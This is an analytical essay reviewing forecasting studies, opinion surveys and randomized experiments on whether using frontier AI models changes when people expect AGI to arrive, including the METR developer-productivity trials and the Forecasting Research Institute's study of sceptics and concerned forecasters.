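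Participants also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2070. The median was 2 percent for the sceptics and 43 percent for the concerned group, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight said a lower risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such fast growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. A forecast of AI's economic effects is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the forecaster thinks AI is.

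### How the researchers scored cruxes

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. Participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an AI catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then used these answers and the participant's current forecast of a catastrophe to calculate its probability if the event did not happen. The current forecast must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is.

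They scored each question in two ways. Its "value of information" is how much a person should expect the answer to change their own forecast. Its "value of discrimination" is how much two people should expect the answer to narrow their disagreement, and this can be negative.

The question that did most to narrow disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues work through the score for the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

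| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To find the expected gap, the researchers need a single probability that METR will find these abilities. They take the geometric mean of the pair's odds. Blake's 15 percent is odds of 0.176 and Yael's 31.5 percent is odds of 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, or a probability of about 22 percent. The expected gap is then

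0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about 1 point less than the current gap, a reduction of 4.6 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35 percent, or 1.22 points, because their score measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities.

The best crux in the study would be expected to close about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael end up further apart, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. They converge only if METR doesn't find them, because Yael then becomes less worried.

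Results for other pairs varied widely. The same question would be expected to remove 23 percent of the disagreement between a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions. Some questions would be expected to widen the gap, including one that asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of catastrophe. Learning the answer would be expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by 10 percent. The concerned group thought this change of view unlikely but would be greatly reassured if it happened, while most sceptics would ignore it.

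### Why the groups still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the disagreement: too little engagement, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different long-run expectations, and different worldviews. The first two are closest to the exposure hypothesis, because both would mean the sceptics were missing something about AI that they could have learned.

The main evidence on whether the two groups engaged with each other's arguments is a survey at the end, in which participants listed the best three arguments for each side. The lists mostly matched. Both groups said the sceptics believed that killing everyone is hard, and that the concerned group believed that making AI safe is a difficult technical problem. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems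 right, because a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list lacked the concerned group's first argument, that many unlikely things must go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them.

The forecasts for 2030 give some idea of whether the sceptics underestimated AI. These are the medians for six of the questions:

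| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI meets the study's standard for coding | 70% | 65% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 10% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 5% | 20% |
| AI can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% |
| AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 10% |
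| METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |

The sceptics expected slightly more of AI than the concerned group did on coding and mathematics, but less on the other questions. The difference was greatest on the METR question, which is about dangerous abilities. So the sceptics did not simply think AI was useless, although they may have underestimated how much it would do on its own.

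The sceptics' answers also suggest that better AI alone would not have made them more worried. The median sceptic would not change their risk forecast at all after learning the outcome of the coding or mathematics question. This counts against the hope that impressive demonstrations will persuade sceptics that AI is dangerous, but not against the exposure hypothesis, which is about when AGI will arrive.

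Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the 2030 questions explain little of the disagreement about risk, but there are reasons for caution. They scored the questions one at a time and did not ask how participants would react if several surprising things happened together. Sceptics' scores also had to be small, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot, without contradicting that forecast, expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it above 1 percent.

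It is also unclear how well people can predict what would change their minds. One question asked about two events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Given ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37 percent. On a version that allowed an hour, the median answer was 17 percent, below their starting forecast. Concerned participants also mostly said that particular AI policies would not affect their forecasts much, but several later lowered their forecasts because of political news.

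The explanation based on long-run expectations has better support. In the thousand-year survey, the groups placed the danger in different centuries, and their written arguments show that they disagreed about what goals AI would have. Concerned participants thought that AI with almost any goal might benefit from removing humans, who could interfere with it or compete for resources. Sceptics replied that harmful goals were a small part of a huge range of possible ones. One pointed out that many people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has tried to exterminate them everywhere on Earth.

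The researchers' last explanation is that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future rarely prove correct. The concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several steps and to precedents such as the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while the concerned group's was whether alignment researchers would become less worried.

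Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned this explanation. One objected that a preference for theoretical arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned group has it on other subjects too. Otherwise, it could be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a long argument, while those who expect continuity can point to the historical record. The study covered only AI, so it can't settle this. "Difference in worldview" may just be a label for the disagreement that the other explanations failed to account for.

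### Whether participants used GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could use it by the time the study began. Some participants probably did. But in the main text of their report, Rosenberg and colleagues don't mention any participant using it or being asked which AI systems they had used. The activities they describe are reading, forecasting, debating on the forum, video calls and sessions with experts. They mention GPT-4 only as a recent event that politicians and the public were reacting to.

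Some sceptics followed the news about AI. When listing the best arguments for concern, one wrote that AI had been developing "far faster than most even relatively recent forecasts suggested". But as with the tournament, there is no record of use, so sceptics who had tried GPT-4 can't be compared with those who had not. With only 11 sceptics, such a comparison would have been suggestive at best.

### Whether the sceptics lacked information

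Journalists concluded that the two sides were not divided by a lack of information. This is reasonable if "information" means the other side's arguments. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, questioned specialists, and could explain most of the case for concern, but none of them ended with a forecast above 2 percent.

It is less reasonable if "information" includes new facts about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues write that participants "did not get very much new evidence" about AI's future from discussion and online comments. The sceptics said that some evidence would change their forecasts. If METR found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise to 1 percent, which is ten times the original figure but still far below the concerned group's forecast.

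The institute's choice of participants also limits what the result can show. All the sceptics had still put the risk of extinction below 1 percent after months of debate in the tournament. Anyone easily persuaded by the arguments for concern had probably already moved above that level, and so could not join the group. Ordinary superforecasters might have changed their minds more, and so might economists, whom the study did not recruit as a group. The sample was also very small. Even if the debate could persuade one sceptic in five, about one in 12 random groups of 11 sceptics would contain nobody it could persuade. In the abstract of the Risk Analysis version on the Wharton School page, the researchers call for research on whether the results hold for other samples of experts and for topics other than AI.

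The larger problem for the exposure hypothesis is that we can't see whether participants changed their forecasts for powerful AI. They forecast the risk of catastrophe at the beginning and the end of the study, but Rosenberg and colleagues give only one set of forecasts for powerful AI. Even a second set would have shown little about timing, because the sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. A sceptic who moved its expected arrival from 2070 to 2040 might have raised that figure by only a few points.

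Any sceptics who tried GPT-4 that spring were using a much weaker system than those available now. GPT-4 could answer questions and write short programs, but it could not do the hour-long coding jobs that Karpathy described. One sceptic wrote during the study that recent improvements in AI "seem domain limited to me". That was a defensible opinion of early 2023 models, but using a later one could change it.

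## Surveys that record both AI use and expected dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's two studies did not record which AI systems the sceptics had used. Researchers can easily fill this gap by asking each survey respondent how much they use AI and when they expect AGI. If the exposure hypothesis is right, people who use frontier models should give earlier dates than otherwise similar people who don't.

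The surveys below give the hypothesis little support. In Sweden, people who thought they knew a lot about AI didn't expect it to match humans at every job any sooner than others did. In 2023, the American public expected AGI much sooner than AI researchers did, though the researchers had far more experience of AI. But almost none of these surveys measured use of frontier models, so they can't refute the hypothesis either.

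### Knowledge of AI and expected dates

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,026 Swedish adults, about a quarter of the random sample invited. Between June and October 2024, respondents rated their knowledge of AI and its possible effects on society from "no knowledge at all" to "very good knowledge". They were then asked whether they thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who thought it would chose one of six periods, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years". They answered similar questions about superintelligent machines beyond human control.

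The correlation between self-rated knowledge and the expected date was 0.019 for AI that can do all jobs and 0.144 for superintelligence. A positive correlation means that people who rated their knowledge higher gave later dates, whereas the exposure hypothesis predicts earlier ones. The first correlation is practically zero. The second is statistically significant but weak, since knowledge accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in dates.

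Only 28 percent of respondents thought AI would ever do all jobs as well as humans, so the first correlation is based on about 265 people. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.10 and 0.14. The survey therefore suggests that a strong relationship is unlikely, but a weak one in either direction is possible.

These are simple correlations, with no adjustment for age or anything else. Older people rated their knowledge lower (a correlation of −0.314), but they also expected superintelligence sooner (−0.190). This would make knowledgeable people seem to give later dates even if knowledge had no effect. The published figures allow a rough correction, called a partial correlation, which estimates the relation between knowledge and dates among people of the same age:

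(0.144 − 0.314 × 0.190) / √((1 − 0.314²) × (1 − 0.190²)) ≈ 0.09.

About 320 people gave a date for superintelligence, so 0.09 is not statistically significant. The same correction for AI that can do all jobs gives −0.02, which is still practically zero. The correction is approximate because the correlation between age and knowledge covers everyone in the survey, while the other figures cover only those who gave a date.

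Leaving out the people who answered "never" could also hide an effect. Suppose that among 100 people who know little about AI, 70 think it will never do every job and 30 expect it to in 12 years. Another 100 people started with the same views, but learning about AI persuaded 20 of the doubters that it will happen in 25 years. Although nobody's forecast became later, the average among those who give a date is about 17 years in the informed group and 12 years in the other, so a survey would find that informed people give later dates.

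In a Swedish survey, Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped respondents by their answers on AI's effects. After adjusting for age, gender and education, they found that people with high self-rated knowledge had 2.78 times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than the one that expected little from AI, good or bad. The optimists mostly expected medical breakthroughs and better living standards, and only 11 percent of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The survey links self-rated knowledge to optimism, but it doesn't show that knowledge affects when people expect AGI.

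Self-reported knowledge of AI is also a poor measure of how much someone uses it. Someone who reads about AI every day but has never used it could reasonably claim good knowledge, and someone who writes code with a frontier model all week might claim little knowledge of its effects on society.

### Surveys that asked about use

In *Early Adoption of Generative AI by Global Business Leaders*, Davis and Li (2024) surveyed alumni of INSEAD, an international business school, about AGI and their own use of AI. The survey ran in July and August 2023 and received 1,207 usable responses. Most respondents were managers, executives or owners, and about a fifth worked in finance, so they were probably more like economists in education and occupation than the general public is.

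Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they were using generative AI in their personal lives, 64 percent said they were using it at work, and 15 percent said "nowhere yet". Fifty-eight percent expected AGI systems to be built within the next ten years, and 11 percent said never. Davis and Li compared the AGI answers across regions and industries. They had the data to compare users with non-users too, but did not publish that comparison.

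Their regional figures allow an indirect comparison. These are the three regions with the most respondents:

| Region | Not yet using generative AI | Expect AGI within 5 years | Expect AGI never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 16.4% | 29.5% | 13.5% |
| North America | 16.4% | 20.7% | 12.1% |
| Asia | 9.5% | 39.1% | 6.2% |

Asia fits the exposure hypothesis, with the fewest non-users and the earliest expected dates. But Europe and North America had the same share of non-users, and respondents in Europe were more likely than those in North America to expect AGI within five years. In South America, 18.8 percent were non-users, the highest share of any region, yet 46.9 percent expected AGI within five years. Only about 30 respondents lived there, so the South American result could easily be due to chance.

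Davis and Li suggest that Europeans may have expected AGI sooner than North Americans because they had interacted less with generative AI. This is the opposite of the exposure hypothesis, but the evidence for it is equally weak. The regional differences in use were not statistically significant, and Europeans were slightly more likely than North Americans to use AI in their personal lives. Even a clear regional pattern wouldn't show that the people who used AI in each region were the ones who expected AGI soon.

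The figures by industry don't support the hypothesis either. About 24 percent of respondents in information technology expected AGI within five years, compared with 32 percent in finance, even though technology workers had presumably used AI more. But the differences between industries were not statistically significant overall, and many technology companies have nothing to do with AI.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They recorded respondents' AI use and when respondents expected the first AI with subjective experience, meaning one that can perceive and feel. This is a different milestone from AGI. They also asked whether AI would need subjective experience to do various tasks as well as humans, including the work of a therapist or judge. No more than half of the researchers thought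 it would for any of the tasks.

The supplement to their study contains exploratory regressions that use age, gender, AI use, political views and religiosity to predict the main answers. These could show whether AI users expect machines with feelings sooner than other people of the same age and politics. But such a result would be weak evidence about AGI timelines, because an economist could become convinced that AI will soon do all office work and still think it will never feel anything.

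The two groups gave very similar forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience. Half of each group gave the year by which they thought the chance was 50 percent, and the median was 2050 for both researchers and the public. Across all the answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' dates. If familiarity with AI had a large effect on such dates, one might expect the researchers' answers to differ from the public's. However, the researchers gave a lower median chance that AI would never have subjective experience, at 10 percent compared with the public's 25 percent.

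### The public and AI researchers in 2023

Two surveys from 2023 found that people who knew more about AI expected AGI later, the opposite of what a simple version of the exposure hypothesis predicts.

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed a sample of 1,099 US adults, balanced to match the census, between May and July 2023. The median respondent expected AGI within two years. Few respondents could have been regular chatbot users, because in a similar sample at the end of 2024 only 29 percent said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI.

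AI researchers, the group with more experience of AI, expected to wait about 22 years longer. Grace and colleagues (2025) published the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task, and doing so more cheaply, by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

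Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers asked their questions. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis left "AGI" undefined to see how people responded to the term itself. Some respondents may have taken it to mean something only a little better than ChatGPT. Respondents had also answered earlier questions about whether AI might cause human extinction, which could have made advanced AI seem closer.

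The two-year median also leaves out everyone who thought AGI would never arrive. Leaving them out can make a population that mostly doubts AGI will ever arrive appear to expect it fairly soon. In the Swedish survey, 72 percent of respondents said AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, so the median answer was "never", but the median among those who gave a date was 11 to 15 years.

The AI researchers' date also depended on wording. They gave 2047 when asked when machines could outperform humans at every task, but 2116 when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their question about "all types of jobs" resembles the one about occupations, so its wording may have made Swedes more sceptical.

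A proponent of the exposure hypothesis could also say that it was meant for people such as economists and superforecasters, who have thought about AI and doubt that AGI is close, and not for the general public. Someone who answers "two years" without having used a chatbot may be repeating headlines or guessing. Some of the 2,778 researchers may also have had little experience using GPT-4, since publishing a paper on AI doesn't require using the best language model every day.

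Those replies are reasonable, but they narrow the hypothesis to the claim that using AI shortens timelines for people who underestimate what AI can do. Other people may overestimate it, and using AI could lengthen their timelines. If half of all non-users expect AGI in 2 years and half in 40, their average is 21 years. If using AI brings everyone who uses it to 21 years, the average for users is the same, and a survey would find no correlation between use and timelines even though use had changed every user's forecast.

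The researchers' median date moved 13 years closer in about a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a similar survey in 2022 gave a median of 2060. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which fits the exposure hypothesis. But the researchers also saw the same test results and news coverage as everyone else, which could also have changed their forecasts. The change is also small compared with the 69-year effect of question wording.

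In newer surveys, the public still expects AGI sooner than experts do. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), reporting on the same series of US surveys in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, describe the public as expecting human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and can outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. A member of the public who thinks of AGI as a very good chatbot could easily agree with these experts about how fast AI will improve and still give an earlier date.

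Experts who know AI well also disagree with one another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey whose median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2030, 17 years earlier than AI researchers' median from 2023. Part of the gap may come from when the surveys took place and how they defined the milestone. But Epoch AI likens the respondents to junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. They would probably have expected AGI early whichever chatbot they used, so a correlation between AI use and short timelines would be hard to interpret.

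### How selection can produce a correlation

If a survey found that people who use frontier models expect AGI much sooner, a selection effect could explain it, even if using the models had never changed anyone's mind.

Imagine 1,000 economists, half of whom expect AGI in 2035 and half in 2060. Those who expect it soon are more curious about AI, so 80 percent of them start using a frontier model, compared with 20 percent of the others. Nobody changes their forecast afterwards. A survey would then find:

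| Group | Expect AGI in 2035 | Expect AGI in 2060 | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 100 | 2040 |
| Non-users | 100 | 400 | 2055 |

In this example, users expect AGI 15 years sooner than non-users on average, and the correlation between using a frontier model and expecting AGI in 2035 is 0.6, which is very high for a survey of opinions. Giving the non-users a subscription would not change their average date, but someone who took the 15-year gap as the effect of use would predict that it would make their date 15 years earlier.

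Selection can even hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose every user is disappointed, as Patel was with his podcast jobs, and adds five years to their forecast. The users' average becomes 2045, still ten years earlier than the non-users' average. The survey would then suggest that using AI shortens timelines, even though it lengthened every user's timeline.

Adjusting for age, education and occupation would not solve this problem, because people's forecasts affect how much they use AI. Two economists of the same age in the same department can use AI to different degrees because they started with different expectations. Researchers would need to know what each person expected before they started using AI. They could survey the same forecasters repeatedly and check whether new users change their dates more than others do. Even then, something else might have led people both to start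 using AI and to change their dates, so an experiment that gives AI access to randomly chosen people is better.

People also choose whether to answer surveys. Davis and Li invited 62,870 alumni and received 1,207 responses, about 2 percent. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, and 6.2 percent of those who received their invitation took part. If heavy users and people with strong views about AGI are both more likely to respond, the relation between AI use and expected dates among respondents can differ from the one in the population. Dreksler and colleagues reduced this risk by telling researchers only that the survey was about AI, and they offered each the equivalent of $50.

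### Why "uses a chatbot" is a poor measure

Even a survey free of selection effects could miss the effect of frontier models if it only asked people whether they use AI. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis give figures on Americans' experience with AI from November and December 2024. They compared a sample of 1,099 adults, balanced to match the census, with 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants:

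| Experience with AI | Census-balanced sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Works with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Owns an AI or robotic device | 29% | 43% |
| None of the experiences listed | 48% | 16% |

More Americans use AI now than in 2024, but the difference between the samples shows that a survey can easily overstate use. The Prolific participants resembled the US population in age and sex, yet were more than twice as likely to have talked to an AI. Dreksler and colleagues recruited their US adults through Prolific, so the "public" they compared with AI researchers probably included a far higher share of AI users than the country as a whole. This may help explain why the two groups gave such similar dates.

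In the census-balanced sample, which had less experience with AI, 17 percent believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11 percent on Prolific. Most researchers think current AI is not sentient. The samples also differed in education, politics and religion, so experience with AI may not explain the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who haven't used AI always underestimate it.

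None of the categories in the table identifies people who have used a frontier model. A conversation with an AI could mean one with a free chatbot, a customer-service bot or a smart speaker. Pauketat and colleagues also asked people how often they interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them and "choose their own behavior", which might include a robot vacuum cleaner. A separate question on "exposure" covered reading and watching material about AI, including films and news, rather than using AI. In the published analyses, this exposure predicts attitudes such as concern for AI's welfare rather than dates for AGI.

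The INSEAD survey has a similar problem. In the summer of 2023, managers who used generative AI at work would have ticked the same box whether they had GPT-4 write code or the free version of ChatGPT write a birthday message. Mollick's informal polls that year suggest that far more people had used the free version.

Mixing these users together can make a real effect hard to detect. Suppose only one chatbot user in ten has tried a frontier model on demanding technical work, and doing so makes a person's expected AGI date ten years earlier. If ordinary chatbot use has no effect, users will on average expect AGI just one year sooner than non-users. In a survey of 500 users and 500 non-users, with a standard deviation of 15 years in the dates they give, chance would often produce a gap that large. A researcher would probably report that use makes no difference, even though it made the dates given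 by 50 users ten years earlier.

A better survey could easily ask respondents which model they used most in the past month, whether they paid for it, and what the hardest task they gave it was. It could also ask roughly how many hours they spent on tasks that hard and when they first used a model that capable. Asking everyone for the probability of AGI by several fixed dates, under one definition, would keep the people who now answer "never" in the analysis. An economist who moved from a 5 percent to a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2040 would then count as having changed their mind, even if they still thought it would probably never arrive.

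## Experiments that gave people AI tools

Researchers can avoid the selection effects found in surveys by randomly choosing who gets AI. Several experiments have done this since 2023, mostly to test whether AI makes people more productive, and a few also asked participants afterwards what they thought of AI. No published experiment appears to have given economists or superforecasters a model and then asked them when AGI will arrive. But the existing experiments do show how using AI changes people's opinions of it, and how people can still hold a mistaken opinion after using it.

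### ChatGPT and office writing

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment that Noy and Zhang ran in January and February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers, two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were told they could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for a document editor, so that both groups had to register for something. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI, and participants earned more money for better grades.

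The group without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. The ChatGPT group took about 40 percent less time, and the quality of its work was 18 percent higher. A third of the ChatGPT group submitted the tool's text without editing it, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less. Two-thirds had never used ChatGPT before, so for many of them this was the first time they had seen AI do part of their job with almost no help.

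Participants then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 10: how worried they were about AI replacing workers in their occupation, how optimistic they were that it would make those workers more productive, and how they felt about the effects of future advances in AI. The ChatGPT group scored higher on all three, by 0.27, 0.38 and 0.21 standard deviations. The increase in worry would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 61st percentile. Participants became both more worried and more optimistic, as one would expect of people who had just raised their estimate of what AI can do.

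These are attitudes, not timelines. A grant writer who sees ChatGPT write good grant applications could worry more about being replaced and still think AGI is 50 years away.

The effects on attitudes also didn't last. The groups no longer differed after two weeks, and they still didn't after two months, although by then 42 percent of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27 percent of the others. Noy and Zhang interpret the change as a short-lived reaction to a first encounter, but they add that the other group may have caught up as ChatGPT became famous. If the reaction wore off, first trying a new model might not change a forecaster's timeline for long. Hands-on exposure may not be essential if the other group caught up, because while some of them tried ChatGPT themselves, others may have learned as much from hearing about it.

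A British experiment that July produced a different result on jobs. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group was no more afraid of losing their jobs and thought better of AI, although the researchers had predicted more fear and a worse opinion. One difference is that Noy and Zhang's American experiment asked about the participant's whole occupation, and people may believe that AI threatens their colleagues more than themselves.

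The British users also became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. A survey that takes about half an hour can make AI seem useful and friendly, so a person could finish it thinking that AGI is both closer and less dangerous than they had thought. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the group that expected AGI sooner was also more worried.

### Developers who thought AI was saving them time

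*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) was a stricter test, because it measured the results of participants' own work as well as their beliefs about it. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 of them with AI allowed, and the jobs took two hours on average. Developers could choose any AI tool, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models in the first half of 2025.

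A coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each job, so the researchers could compare each developer's work with and without it. This let them detect an effect with only 16 developers. They also asked economists and machine-learning experts to forecast the result.

| | Change in completion time with AI available |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
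| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, so the true slowdown may have been slight, but a 20 percent speed-up is very hard to reconcile with the data. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had made them faster. On a job that would take two hours without AI, they thought they had taken 1 hour 36 minutes, but the average was 2 hours 23 minutes. They had also expected a speed-up before the trial, when they were 43 percentage points too optimistic, and their experience reduced that error by only 4 points.

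The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they never did the same job both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the two directly. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some developers also found that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

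This trial is the best evidence that people can use a good model on work they know thoroughly and still form a false impression of the model. It is a limited test of the exposure hypothesis, though, because most of the developers had already spent tens to hundreds of hours with language models, so it shows the effect of more use rather than first use. It also measured how much AI helps an expert, whereas an AGI timeline depends more on what AI can do by itself. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone could often get the core of such jobs right, although they left out documentation and tests. The paper calls this immense progress compared with a year or two before. A developer who misjudged the time savings might therefore still have been right to think that AI was advancing quickly.

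The experts' forecasts are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which assumes that economists think less of current AI than specialists do. The two groups' forecasts were one percentage point apart, and both were far too optimistic. The economists were mostly academics and PhD students at leading universities, and they were paid for their forecasts, which they made after reading a detailed description of the trial. They may have been unusually interested in AI, and they could have relied on earlier experiments rather than their own use of it, since those experiments had reported that AI cut the time for assigned programming tasks by 21 and 56 percent. Still, if these economists expected AGI later than the machine-learning experts did, it was probably not because they thought AI was helping programmers less.

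### Newer tools, and people who would not give them up

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code that can work through tasks on their own. The data covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't prove that AI saved time.

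METR nevertheless thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and by more than the figures suggest, because some developers now refused to work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they were holding back some tasks because a coin toss might rule out using AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept that restriction. As a result, the experiment lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

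A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates that AI sped up developers' work by 6 percent over the whole sample and by 12 percent on tasks where they had predicted a substantial time saving. So the developers had some sense of where AI would help. For the developer whom AI helped most, the estimate is 25 percent.

The refusals suggest a practical problem with testing the exposure hypothesis. The economists who think most highly of AI may now decline to take part in the ideal experiment because they might get the older model, or they may take part and use the better one anyway. The experiment would then suffer from the same selection effect as surveys.

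The follow-up also makes the developers' original mistake look less serious. In early 2025 they wrongly believed that AI was saving them 20 percent of their time. By the end of the year, the best estimate of the time saved by the returning developers was 18 percent. When a technology improves this fast, someone who overestimates it may only be a few months early, and that error would hardly matter for a forecast decades ahead.

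Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed a larger group of 349 technical workers, without random assignment. Half of them regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One version of the question also covered other years, and the medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents therefore thought the multiplier had grown by about 54 percent in the past year and expected it to grow by 25 percent in the next. These answers show that people can be very impressed by frontier tools and still expect the gains to slow down, although they are not forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

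People who used AI more reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR weakly favours the explanation that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. AI may also help less with the work they do. If METR's explanation is right, knowing about one careful measurement led its staff to correct their estimates, which everyday use of AI had not led the developers in the trial to do.

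### Giving people information instead of access

Only one of these experiments asked participants for dates, and it had them read a text instead of use a model. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the study, which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace people in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The year given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's.

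In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts that people read were up to 34 years apart, but this made no meaningful difference to when they expected job losses. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment, but shorter timelines generally did not raise it further. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because readers found it more believable.

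Nobody in the study used a model, so the result fits two explanations equally well. People's expected dates for AGI may be hard to change by any means. A proponent of the exposure hypothesis could instead argue that reading a forecast by unnamed experts is no substitute for using a model.

Specialists were no easier to persuade with short texts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with a background in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI, including how much of a priority it should be, before and after reading one. None of the texts changed their answers significantly.

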